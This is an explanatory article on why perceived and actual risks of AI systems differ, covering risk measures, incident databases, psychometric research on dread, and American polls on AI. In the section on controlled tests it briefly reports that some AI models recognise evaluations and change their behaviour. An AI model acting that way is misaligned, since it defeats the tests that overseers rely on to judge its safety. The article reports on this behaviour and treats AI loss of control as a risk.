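# Perceived and actual risk of AI systems: why they differ and what follows

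## What "perceived risk" and "actual risk" mean

Perceived risk is how dangerous a person judges something to be. Actual risk is the probability and severity of harm, estimated as accurately as records, tests or forecasts allow. The two often differ for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which range from chatbots and medical software to driverless taxis. Perceived risk influences which systems people use, what governments restrict and how much companies spend on safety.

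Psychologists and engineers argued about the gap between perceived and actual risk long before chatbots existed, mostly over nuclear power and toxic chemicals. In *The Risk Game*, the psychologist Paul Slovic disputed the view, held by critics of the public, that experts measure the real risk while lay people react with emotion. He read the research as showing that much of the public's concern is about features of a hazard that technical assessments leave out, such as who bears the risk and whether they chose it. Experts and the public can each be wrong about a given AI system, so the terms "perceived risk" and "actual risk" must not assume that either group is right.

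### Hazard, risk and exposure

A hazard is something that can cause harm, whatever the chance that it does. A chatbot that can state a wrong drug dose is a hazard even if it does so once in a million answers. Risk adds how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. HealthKnowledge's *Risk and hazard*, a teaching text for public health, gives the usual formula, the probability of an accident multiplied by the losses per accident:

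risk = probability of harm × severity of harm

Suppose one system costs its user $10 in one use out of 1,000, and another costs its user $10,000 in one use out of a million. Both have an expected loss of one cent per use, so they are equal under the formula. But a user of the second system would probably want to know that a $10,000 loss is possible.

Risk analysts acknowledge this limit of the formula. In the *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018) list the product of probability and severity as one measure among several and add that no such measure is risk itself. They write that expected harm is informative for large populations and for individual risk, but not otherwise. It is least helpful for rare and enormous events. A one-in-a-million chance each year of killing eight billion people has the same expected toll as a hazard that reliably kills 8,000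 people a year, but few would call those the same problem.

Exposure is the amount of use, such as miles, queries or users, by which an analyst divides the number of harms to get a rate. Industrial safety engineers use a fatal accident rate, which Aven and colleagues define as expected deaths per 100 million hours of exposure. Epidemiologists similarly divide the number of people who suffer the harm by the population at risk (Encyclopedia of Public Health, 2008). In its risk lexicon, OPSS, the British product safety regulator, asks analysts to establish both the risk per unit of exposure and the level of exposure. A person deciding whether to use a system needs the first figure, while a regulator estimating the total harm across a country has to multiply the two.

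### Why incident counts mislead

Most of what the public hears about AI harm comes as incidents, without any exposure attached. Take two invented systems whose harms are equally severe:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported harms | 50 | 5 |
| Uses | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Reported harms per million uses | 5 | 50 |

System B is ten times riskier per use but has a tenth as many reports. Its rate is uncertain because it is based on only five events, with a 95% interval of about 16 to 117 per million uses. Even the low end of that range is well above System A's rate. A newspaper reader would still worry more about System A. That worry is partly justified, because System A has done more damage in total.

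Dividing by exposure does not give the actual risk, because the table counts only reported harms. If journalists report one in twenty of System A's harms and half of System B's, the true totals are 1,000 and 10, and both systems cause 100 harms per million uses. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) identify three things that a raw count mixes together: how often harm occurs per unit of use, how much use there is, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. A rise in reports may come from any of them.

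They measured this distortion in one case by comparing the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news coverage, with collision reports from California, where companies that test autonomous vehicles must by law report every collision within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database held between zero and four autonomous-vehicle incidents a month, while the state's files held as many as 22 collisions a month. The two monthly counts were barely correlated (0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match), and shifting one of them by up to six months to allow for late reporting did not produce a significant match. News coverage skips minor collisions, so the database may still catch most of the serious ones. But it is close to useless for tracking trends, and it does not show that the miles driven were growing, which readers would need to know before inferring a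 flat risk from a flat count.

Most AI systems have no such official file. For deepfakes (synthetic video, images or audio of real people), Abraham and colleagues had to estimate exposure from the popularity of deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Raw incident counts surged in 2023. After adjustment for tool availability and media attention, the rise began in March 2022, so in this case the raw count showed it late. GitHub stars are a weak measure of exposure because they record how many people liked a tool, not how many deepfakes those people made with it.

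Incident records also depend on who publishes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), draws its largest block of records from one independent research site. Companies that diligently disclose their failures are more visible in it, and safeguards that worked seldom appear. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors, notes that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies and miss incidents the media did not cover.

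Such counts still spread quickly. Early in 2026, a blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake-enabled fraud "now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline about deepfake fraud on an industrial scale and credited it to a "study". They expect incident reports without context to lead people to believe that AI is becoming more hazardous, when in fact it is becoming more common.

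### Measuring what people perceive

Aven and colleagues define risk perception as a person's subjective judgement or appraisal of risk. Researchers cannot observe this judgement directly, but they have three main ways of measuring it.

The easiest way to measure perceived risk is to ask people to rate a technology's risk from 1 to 7, but their answers may contain very little information about risk. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2011) argues that differently worded risk questions all measure one general disposition, "an affective 'yay' or 'boo' almost", and that small differences between the answers are probably noise. *Developing a Broadly Applicable Measure of Risk Perception* (Wilson, Zwickle and Walpole, 2019) found that many survey measures were either generic or confined to probability, which leaves out how bad people think the harm would be. A 6 on such a scale also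 doesn't correspond to any number of deaths or dollars, so ratings can show that people fear one system more than another, but not that they fear it too much.

Stated probabilities avoid that problem because researchers can compare them directly with measured rates. However, most people have trouble judging very small probabilities consistently. When researchers asked American college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5%. They later gave members of the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. It is unclear which figure, if either, the respondents believed.

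Researchers can also infer perceived risk from behaviour, such as whether people buy the product, switch it off, or check its output. Acting takes money or effort, so behaviour is harder to fake than an opinion. But behaviour also reflects everything else that affects a choice. Someone who asks a chatbot a medical question may think it is safe, or may think it is dangerous but have no doctor to ask.

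### What stands in for actual risk

Actual risk is no easier to observe. Aven and colleagues point out that the long-run frequency of an event is generally unknown, so analysts must estimate it. For AI, analysts have four kinds of evidence on which to base the estimate.

Observed rates, meaning recorded harms divided by exposure, are the most direct estimates of actual risk. They require that the harm has already happened often enough to measure and that somebody reported it. Developers also replace AI systems so often that last year's rate may describe a product no longer on sale.

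Controlled tests can assess a system before release and include harms too dangerous to wait for. But tests only partly resemble real use. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), which announced an assessment by more than 100 experts, says that some AI models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour in response. A good test result is weaker evidence when the system may have recognised the test.

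When neither records nor tests can measure a risk, analysts build a model. They break a possible disaster into parts, estimate each one and multiply the estimates. For an attack with AI help, the inputs might be the chance that an attacker tries, the chance that the system assists, the chance that the attack then works, and the number of people it would hurt. The errors multiply too, so if each of those four inputs could be off by a factor of three, the result could be off by a factor of 81. Slovic points out that a nuclear engineer's accident estimate likewise rests on a model full of assumptions and on inputs that depend on judgment.

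Experts can forecast anything, including events with no precedent, so it may take decades to learn who was right. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) brought together specialists and "superforecasters", generalists recruited for their skill at prediction. Participants argued about threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, most of all about AI in the long run, and neither group materially changed the other's views. At least one group must be badly wrong, but the study can't show which.

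Slovic draws a more radical conclusion from difficulties like these. He argues that dangers are real, but that there is no such thing as "real risk" or "objective risk", because people invented the concept of risk and choose how to measure it. The best evidence for this is that between 1950 and 1970 American coal mines became much less risky when measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but marginally riskier when measured by deaths per employee. Both figures are correct. A government that needs a fixed amount of coal will look at deaths per ton, and a union leader will look at deaths per employee.

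The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of the two invented systems. Suppose System A's ten million uses come from 10,000 people, and System B's 100,000 uses come from 50,000 people. System A then causes 5 harms per 1,000 users and System B causes 0.1, so A is fifty times riskier per user even though it is safer per use. In *Defining Risk*, Fischhoff, Watson and Hope (1984) called the choice of a definition a political act because it expresses the definers' values about which consequences matter most.

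This is a strong argument against speaking of *the* risk of a system without naming a measure, but some estimates are still better than others. Once someone has chosen a measure, such as deaths per employee or harms per million uses, their figure can be right or wrong, and better records will bring it closer to the truth. "Actual risk" is a usable term in that limited sense.

### Three kinds of gap

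In the simplest case, perceived risk differs from actual risk because people misjudge how large the risk is. For example, someone might believe that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one out of a hundred answers, when careful tests find it in one out of ten thousand. If the tests are sound, that person is factually wrong.

In the second kind of gap, people rank risks in a different order. Someone can misjudge the size of risks and still rank them correctly, for example by overestimating every danger tenfold. Slovic describes a well-known disagreement over order in the United States, where the public saw the cleanup of toxic waste sites as the most serious environmental problem, while experts considered indoor air pollution a more serious health risk than the public did. If both groups were ranking by expected deaths, at least one was mistaken, but they may have been using different criteria.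 Slovic reports that experts tend to equate riskiness with expected deaths, whereas the public also weighs qualities such as dread, uncertainty and lack of control. Two people who use different criteria can disagree about the order without either being wrong, so a researcher has to establish what criteria each used before calling the difference an error.

The third gap concerns acceptable risk, the level of risk that a person or society is willing to bear. A hospital and a patient may agree that a diagnostic system misses one tumour in a thousand, yet the hospital may want to use it while the patient refuses. Measuring the miss rate again would not show that the patient is wrong, because the two already agree on it. The National Academies' *Understanding Hazards and Risks* explains that equal risks may not concern people equally, because they may believe that certain people deserve special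 protection or that certain injuries are especially to be avoided. The patient could be mistaken about the system's benefits, or about how many tumours a human radiologist misses, but neither would be a mistake about the size of this risk.

Everyday language hides the distinction. Aven and colleagues define "safe" as without unacceptable risk, so a person who calls an AI system unsafe may be reporting a belief about how often it fails, a strict standard, or both. What people accept can also change with how the risk is described. In an experiment that Slovic describes, people imagined they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. 18% chose radiation when the researchers gave the odds as chances of survival, but 44% did when the same odds were given as chances of death. The wording affected physicians as much as everyone else.

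People can overestimate or underestimate the size of a risk. If driverless taxis injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on the same streets, a passenger who turns one down as too dangerous and drives home instead has overestimated the risk. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, and takes both without checking, has underestimated the risk if they assume the answer is as reliable as a pharmacist's. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that general-purpose AI systems still fabricate information and give misleading medical advice.

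## Why some dangers frighten people more than others

Research that began around 1970 suggests why people make both of these mistakes. Psychologists asked people to rate nuclear power, cars, X-rays and other older technologies to find out which qualities make a danger frightening. Some of their findings have held up for decades, but others have much weaker support, including the popular idea that people fear a technology because it is new.

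### Voluntary and involuntary risks

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to work out how much risk a society will accept in return for a benefit. He reasoned that when people continue an activity for decades, they have settled on a balance of benefits and deaths they find acceptable. This method is called revealed preferences because it infers what people want from what they do.

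Starr drew three tentative conclusions. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk seemed to grow with the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable. People also seemed to judge other risks against the death rate from disease.

Starr's numbers did not hold up when Otway and Cohen (1975) refitted his data in *Revealed Preferences*. They found that the risk of voluntary activities rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8, not 3. The curve for involuntary risks had only four points: cars, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so their position on the graph was arbitrary, and without them the exponent rose to about 6. The two refitted curves also crossed, so there was no constant ratio between voluntary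 and involuntary risks. The benefit of electricity could be $1,000 or $100 per person, depending on how it was calculated.

Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and personal control play an important part in which risks people accept. Their deeper objection was that accident records show the risks people ran, which may differ from the risks they thought they were running. A driver in 1920 may have accepted the danger of cars, or may have had no idea how large it was. Researchers therefore had to ask people how dangerous they thought an activity was.

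### Dread and unknown risk

*How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), by Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, founded what became known as the psychometric paradigm, a research programme that has people rate many hazards on many qualities to find what drives perceived risk. The researchers recruited members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, in Oregon, along with their husbands. One group judged the benefits to society of 30 activities and technologies, from food colouring to handguns, and another judged the risk of dying from them. Each volunteer in the risk group gave the least risky item a 10 and scaled the rest against it, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky.

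Everyone then said how much safer each item would have to be before its risk was acceptable, and rated all 30 on nine seven-point scales:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death is immediate or delayed
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- whether skill or care can avert the harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
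- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

The nine scales overlap a great deal. For example, volunteers who saw a risk as involuntary usually saw it as poorly understood too. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many overlapping measures with a few underlying ones. They averaged the ratings for each hazard and calculated how strongly each pair of scales moved together across the 30 hazards. They then searched for the combination of scales that captured the most variation, and for a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that captured the most of what remained.

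The first factor accounted for 59% of the variation and the second for 21%. New, involuntary and poorly understood hazards scored high on the first, which later papers called unknown risk. The second depended mainly on how likely a mishap was to be fatal, then on dread and the potential for catastrophe, and became known as dread risk. The familiar version of the theory, in which dread also includes a lack of control, comes from follow-up studies that *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) brought to a wide audience.

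The same group of psychologists compared laypeople with experts in *Rating the Risks*. Besides the League members, they surveyed students, members of a business and professional club, and fifteen people who worked in risk assessment. These were the ranks for three of the 30 items, where 1 is the riskiest:

| | League members | Students | Club members | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
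| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

Laypeople and experts roughly agreed about cars but disagreed sharply about the two sources of radiation. Laypeople also disagreed with each other about nuclear power, which the club members ranked much lower than the League members and students did.

The experts' ratings followed annual deaths very closely, while the lay ratings did so only moderately. League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an ordinary year but still rated it the riskiest item, so ignorance of the death toll does not explain the difference. They were thinking of a disastrous year, in which almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of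 two million to one against it in a given year. The figures are not quite comparable, because prompt deaths exclude those from later cancers, but the laypeople were plainly imagining a worse accident than the engineers were.

Four things predicted the League members' and students' ratings almost perfectly: dread, how likely a mishap was to be fatal, and their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. None of the nine qualities predicted the experts' ratings, but there were only fifteen experts, which is weak evidence about experts in general. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* disputes the general claim. It reports that experts see about as much risk as the public does, and for the same reasons, unless their job is to assess or manage that risk.

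Radiation allows the clearest comparison because the physical agent is the same in different settings. Slovic (2012) reports in *The perception gap* that surveys consistently find the public sees high risk in nuclear power and nuclear waste but much lower risk in medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses. Most radiation experts rate the risks of nuclear power and waste lower than the public does, and those of X-rays and radon higher.

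### The study repeated after 35 years

In August 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber asked Americans recruited online almost the same questions about the same 30 items, and kept the answers of 75 of them (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). The order of the risks had barely changed since 1978 (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 means an identical order). Two factors again accounted for most of the variation (84%). Dread had become more important and now included involuntary and uncontrollable risks.

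Nuclear power moved the most. In 1978 it was an extreme case on both factors. By 2013 it ranked only tenth of the 30 on unknown risk but still had the second-highest perceived risk, behind handguns. People still saw nuclear power as risky after they had become used to it, so fear of a technology won't necessarily fade once it is no longer new.

Other results fit the popular version of the theory badly. In the 1978 data, perceived risk was related to dread and to the severity of accidents, but hardly at all to whether a risk was voluntary (a correlation of 0.08), controllable (-0.04) or new (0.05). In 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber found that people saw hazards that scored higher on the unknown factor as less risky. Once they held the other qualities constant, newer and less voluntary hazards did seem riskier, but so, contrary to the theory, did more controllable ones.

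These last estimates are fragile because they come from fitting nine overlapping qualities to only 30 hazards. The least understood hazards on the list were mild ones like food colouring, while the deadliest, like handguns and smoking, were well understood. The list therefore cannot show how people react to something both poorly understood and possibly catastrophic, which is how many people describe advanced AI.

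In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings on the same nine scales for a much longer list of 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence. One dominant factor, made up largely of dread and fatality, correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. Unknown risk did not form a clean second factor, since newness and lack of knowledge were at least as closely tied to the first factor as to the second. Hussain and colleagues concluded that the split into dread and unknown may be too simple.

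In the 2013 study, how risky people thought something was also didn't predict how much safer they wanted it to be. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, 77 on a scale that started at 10, but the average participant thought their current risk was about acceptable. Cars scored only 50, yet participants who had rated risks wanted them nearly eight times safer. In 1978, by contrast, people wanted the largest reductions in the risks they rated highest. People who say in a survey that they fear an AI system therefore don't necessarily want it restricted.

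### Averages and individuals

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has been the theory's most persistent critic. His *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) reports that the psychometric model explains only about 20% of the variation in raw answers. The figure may be nearer 15% for how much risk people will tolerate, according to Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*. Yet the nine scales explained 82% of the variation in the ratings that Hussain and colleagues collected. The figures differ mostly because the psychometric researchers average everyone's answers before analysing them and Sjöberg does not.

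Both figures can come from the same data. Suppose the average ratings of different hazards have a variance of 1, individuals scatter around those averages with a variance of 3, and dread and the other qualities explain 80% of the differences between hazards but none of the differences between people. Individual answers then have a total variance of 4, of which these qualities explain 0.8, or 20%. If a researcher averages 100 people's answers for each hazard, the variance from individual scatter falls from 3 to 0.03. The qualities still explain 0.8, but the total variance is now 1.03, so their share rises to 78%.

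*A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* calls the higher figure a "statistical illusion", which is too harsh. The figure is correct for explaining why the public fears nuclear power more than X-rays, and is misleading only if used to explain why one person fears nuclear power and another does not.

In defense of the model, *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm* (Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2007) accepts that averaging inflates the results, but points out that most studies without averaging also examined differences among people instead of differences among hazards. Either change could have caused the fall in explanatory power. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) reported that the usual factors explain individuals' judgments better than researchers had thought. So the 20% figure may be somewhat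 low, but nobody has shown that dread predicts individuals' judgments nearly as well as it predicts averages.

Sjöberg also disputes which qualities matter. He found that the model improved considerably when it included a factor for "unnatural" risk, the sense that a technology interferes with nature. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* adds that novelty matters little, which agrees with the 1978 data, and that researchers have measured dread badly. The measure of dread may be circular, since telling a researcher that you dread something is not very different from telling them that it seems dangerous.

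### Feelings, memories and small probabilities

The affect heuristic is one proposed explanation of how feelings about a hazard become judgments of risk, which ratings of dread don't show. It is a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risk and the benefit of something from one overall good or bad feeling about it. On this account, the more someone likes a technology, the more useful and less dangerous they judge it to be. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a survey of German attitudes to AI, describes this inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit as a common finding across technologies.

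People tend to judge a technology as less risky when they think it is more beneficial. In the real world one would expect risk and benefit to rise together, because few people keep using things that are both dangerous and useless. The best evidence that feeling produces the inverse link comes from experiments by Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). The link became stronger when participants had to answer quickly and so had less time to think. When participants read only about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power, their judgments of its risk often shifted as well. Those who read that it was very beneficial tended to conclude that it was also safer, although they had learned nothing about its safety.

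The link between perceived risk and perceived benefit does not appear in every study. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no correlation between the average ratings of the two across 30 hazards, and nuclear power scored high on both. One group rated the risks and another rated the benefits, so the study could not show whether the same person's two judgments moved together. But if shared feelings dominated the public's judgments, the averages should still have been somewhat correlated.

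A second shortcut, availability, is to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues tested this in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978) by asking people how often Americans died from 41 causes. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease did, when disease killed about fifteen times as many. Accidents make the news, but most stroke deaths don't. Talking about a danger can also make it seem more likely, even when nothing has happened. In the 1970s biologists publicly discussed the hypothetical risks of recombinant DNA, or splicing genes from different organisms, and won praise for their responsibility. As the speculation spread, the public debate grew heated and critics turned on the scientists who had raised the concern.

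Strong feelings can also lead people to ignore how unlikely an outcome is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this probability neglect. In an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), people said how much they would pay to avoid a possible loss of $20 or a possible painful electric shock:

| Chance of the outcome | To avoid losing $20 | To avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

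The typical payment to avoid losing money rose eighteenfold as the chance of the loss went from 1% to 99%, while the typical payment to avoid the shock less than doubled. Most participants seem to have been reacting to the thought of the shock itself. If people react to a frightening AI disaster in the same way, learning that it is ten times more or less likely may hardly change how afraid they are.

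It is uncertain how much of the gap these shortcuts explain. Sjöberg judged that availability and other heuristics account for only a minor part of perceived risk. The evidence for availability is strongest when people estimate frequencies, such as how often different causes of death occur, but people rating a risk are not only estimating its frequency.

### How alarm spreads

Most people learn about nuclear accidents or misbehaving AI from other people. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wanted to explain why some risks that experts consider minor cause so much public concern and economic damage. They compared information about a hazard to a signal passing through a series of amplifiers. Scientists, journalists, campaigners, officials and friends each choose which facts to pass on and add an interpretation. People then act on what they hear by refusing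 a product, suing its maker or demanding a new law, and these actions have consequences far from the original event. The same process can weaken a signal, so that a serious but routine danger attracts little attention.

Slovic argued that people treat some accidents as signals about what may come. His main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody at the time but led to stricter regulation and heavy costs for the whole nuclear industry. A train crash that kills many people may cause little concern beyond the victims' families, because trains are familiar and well understood. A small accident in a poorly understood system is more alarming because it suggests that the operators don't have the system under control. This reaction is sometimes sensible, since one failure can reveal a fault that many other systems share.

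*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a more specific mechanism, the availability cascade, which the two discuss again in "This Month's Risk", a chapter of Sunstein's *Risk and Reason* (2002). Someone voices a fear, and others who know little about the matter take this as evidence and repeat it. The more often people hear the claim, the more easily it comes to mind and the more plausible it seems. Some people who have doubts keep quiet because they don't want to appear callous or ignorant, which makes agreement look wider than it is. Activists, companies and politicians who understand the process can start a cascade on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein's main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste, where they thought the public was more alarmed than the evidence of harm justified.

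A cascade can start from a true claim, so a fear that spread this way isn't necessarily excessive. Cascades can also make people complacent, if everyone assumes a product is safe because everyone else uses it. The importance of cascades is hard to measure. Sjöberg concluded that research had not clearly linked media content to perceived risk, which is a problem for any theory that relies heavily on news coverage.

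### Road deaths after 11 September 2001

After hijackers crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying for a while and some drove instead. Driving is far more dangerous per mile than flying, so dread of one risk may have led people to take a larger and more familiar one.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer tested this in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004). He compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with those in the same months of the previous five years, and estimated that about 350 additional people had died, more than died aboard the four planes. When he later looked at a full year, his estimate rose to about 1,500. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) adjusted for weather, road conditions and existing trends, and estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, nearly three times Gigerenzer's monthly figure for the same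 period. Their estimate of the total was up to 2,300.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the extra road deaths as well as the number. Su, Tran and colleagues (2009) found that fatal crashes had increased in the Northeast, close to the attacks, without a matching increase in driving there. More of the drivers in those crashes received citations for alcohol or drugs. Su, Tran and colleagues suggested that stress was making people drive worse, in which case the deaths had little to do with avoiding planes. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) replied by comparing all the states, and found that deaths rose most where driving rose most. Both explanations could be partly right. There is good evidence that people drove instead of flying, but any death toll attributed to that change depends on what the researcher assumes would have happened otherwise.

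In October 2001 nobody could rule out more hijackings, so the earlier safety record of airlines was a poor guide to the risk of the next flight. People who drove instead of flying at that time were therefore not clearly irrational. The case against their choice is much stronger by the following summer, when there had been no further attacks and Gigerenzer's figures still showed extra road deaths.

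### Mistakes or different values

Researchers who accept this evidence can still disagree about what it implies. In *Risk within Reason*, the economists Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) called society's management of risk deeply flawed. They thought it put too much weight on unlikely but striking dangers and on frontier technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, and too little on voluntary risks such as cars and diet. Their criticism is hard to answer if the goal is to save as many lives as possible.

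Slovic's answer is that people have other goals, such as fairness and consent. A factory may save lives overall while placing all of its danger on one poor neighbourhood, whose residents never agreed to it. That is an improvement if only deaths count, but the residents may reasonably object. Many people also think a disaster that wipes out a town is worse than the same number of deaths scattered over a country, because it also destroys a community. In *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, Linnerooth-Bayer responded similarly to Zeckhauser and Viscusi's charge, asking whether it is irrational to be averse to catastrophe or to want risk distributed equally.

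Sunstein replied to Slovic in *The Laws of Fear* (2002), a review of Slovic's collected papers. He agreed that governments should take fairness and consent into account, but doubted that these values explain most of the disagreement between experts and the public. He argued that people often have the facts wrong, because they rely on vivid examples or think about the danger and forget the benefit. He also thought that "voluntary" was too crude a category, because whether someone has chosen a risk depends on how much they know about it and how hard it would be to avoid, both of which come in degrees.

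In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Slovic, Dan Kahan and others argued that people's cultural commitments shape what they believe about risks, so an expert who overrides those beliefs also overrides the values behind them. Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that a belief about how many people a technology will kill can be false, whatever commitments led someone to hold it, and that officials have no duty to defer to it.

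The nuclear ratings partly support both men. The League members knew that nuclear power killed few people in a normal year, and their concern about catastrophe was a legitimate reason to rate it differently from the experts. But many of them also expected tens of thousands of deaths in a bad year, a factual claim that evidence could correct. A practical test is to give people the best available figures and see whether they change their minds. If they believe the figures, any remaining disagreement is more likely to be about values.

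### What the theory predicts for AI

Few studies apply this theory to AI. Hussain and colleagues collected ratings of AI as a single item, so their data cannot separate driverless cars from chatbots. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) assume that AI is typically high in novelty and low in perceived control, but they did not have people rate it on dread or unknown risk. They sorted 5,255 American adults by their answers to nine survey questions about AI and found four groups. The most alarmed group made up 29% of the sample. People who were more worried about AI also saw speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards as more serious. Part of the fear of AI may therefore come from a general tendency to see danger rather than from any feature of AI systems.

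With those limits, the theory still gives predictions about particular uses. The last column of this table gives the expected error compared with an ordinary danger that does equal harm:

| Use of AI | Control and choice | Novelty and visibility | Expected fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Passengers choose the ride but cannot steer; pedestrians choose nothing | New; crashes are public and easy to picture | Too high |
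| Chatbot for medical questions | The user starts, steers and ends the conversation | Soon familiar; a wrong answer looks like a right one | Too low |
| Agent that handles a user's email and files | The user grants access and expects to be able to stop it | New, but does familiar chores; damage may surface late | Too low among users |
| Automated screening of loan or benefit applicants | Applicants have no say | Applicants may not know it is happening | Too low until a scandal, then possibly too high |

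Driverless taxis and chatbots show the difference most clearly, because nearly every mechanism makes the taxis more frightening and the chatbots less so. A driverless crash is vivid and newsworthy, and people may take it as a warning about every other car that runs the same software. That inference has some merit, because a software fault can be present in a whole fleet, while a human driver's mistake is little evidence about other drivers. Bad advice from a chatbot harms one person at a time, usually in private, and often nobody traces the harm back to the advice. If the affect heuristic works for AI as it does for older technologies, people who find chatbots useful will also tend to think they are safe.

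Fear of software that screens applicants is harder to predict, because the theories conflict on hidden harms. In the classic account, dangers people can't observe frighten them more. According to research on availability, people neglect dangers they never see, so applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to fear it. The 2013 replication favours the second view, since its participants rated the less known hazards as less risky.

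Human extinction caused by AI, or a permanent loss of control to it, would be involuntary, uncontrollable and fatal on the largest possible scale. It has every quality of a dreaded risk, so the theory predicts intense fear among people who picture it clearly. But it has never happened, so people have no memories of it to draw on, and many may rarely think about it. Because of probability neglect, those who do picture it may feel much the same about a chance of one in ten as about one in a million. Psychology can explain why some people are terrified of this outcome and others ignore it, but judging which group is closer to the truth requires an estimate of the risk itself.

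## What surveys show about the public and the experts

By late 2026, more Americans had a negative view of AI than a positive one, and nearly three quarters were at least somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival. AI researchers have usually been more optimistic, although a survey reported in November 2026 found that over half of them wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. All of these figures depend on how the questions were worded, often heavily, and all of them measure perceived risk, since the experts were also giving opinions.

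### How worried Americans are

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys from 2026 that all used random samples. Roser left out polls of volunteers who sign up online because they can be very inaccurate. In one such volunteer poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when the Pew Research Center put the same question to a random sample, 3% agreed.

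In all five surveys negative views outnumbered positive ones, but the margin varied enormously. This table shows the results from Pew and from Quinnipiac University, together with a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC that Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*:

| Poll | Negative answer | Middle answer or none | Positive answer | Negative answers per positive one |
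|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 52% more concerned than excited | 39% | 9% more excited than concerned | 5.8 |
| Quinnipiac, March | 55% expect more harm than good | 11% | 34% expect more good than harm | 1.6 |
| AP-NORC, reported in October | 64% say AI is developing too fast | 28% | 8% say too slowly | 8.0 |

Pew offered a middle answer, and 37% of people chose it. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 11% gave neither a positive nor a negative answer. The negative share was almost the same in both polls, but the positive share was nearly four times as high in Quinnipiac's. This suggests that many people in Pew's middle group would have leaned towards optimism if pressed. The comparison is rough, since Pew asked about feelings in an online panel and Quinnipiac asked for a prediction by telephone. But Pew's 9% is probably far too low an estimate of the share of Americans who expect AI to do good.

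The AP-NORC figures are the most lopsided of the three, but they measure opinions about the speed of AI development. A person can be excited about AI and still think companies are developing it too fast.

In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and found that 38% were very concerned and 35% were somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is a fair reading, but people who believe this may have very different estimates of how large the risk is. Given what is at stake, someone could reasonably be somewhat concerned whether they put the chance of extinction at one in 10,000 or one in three. Like other ratings, the 73% therefore can't show whether people fear extinction too much or too little.

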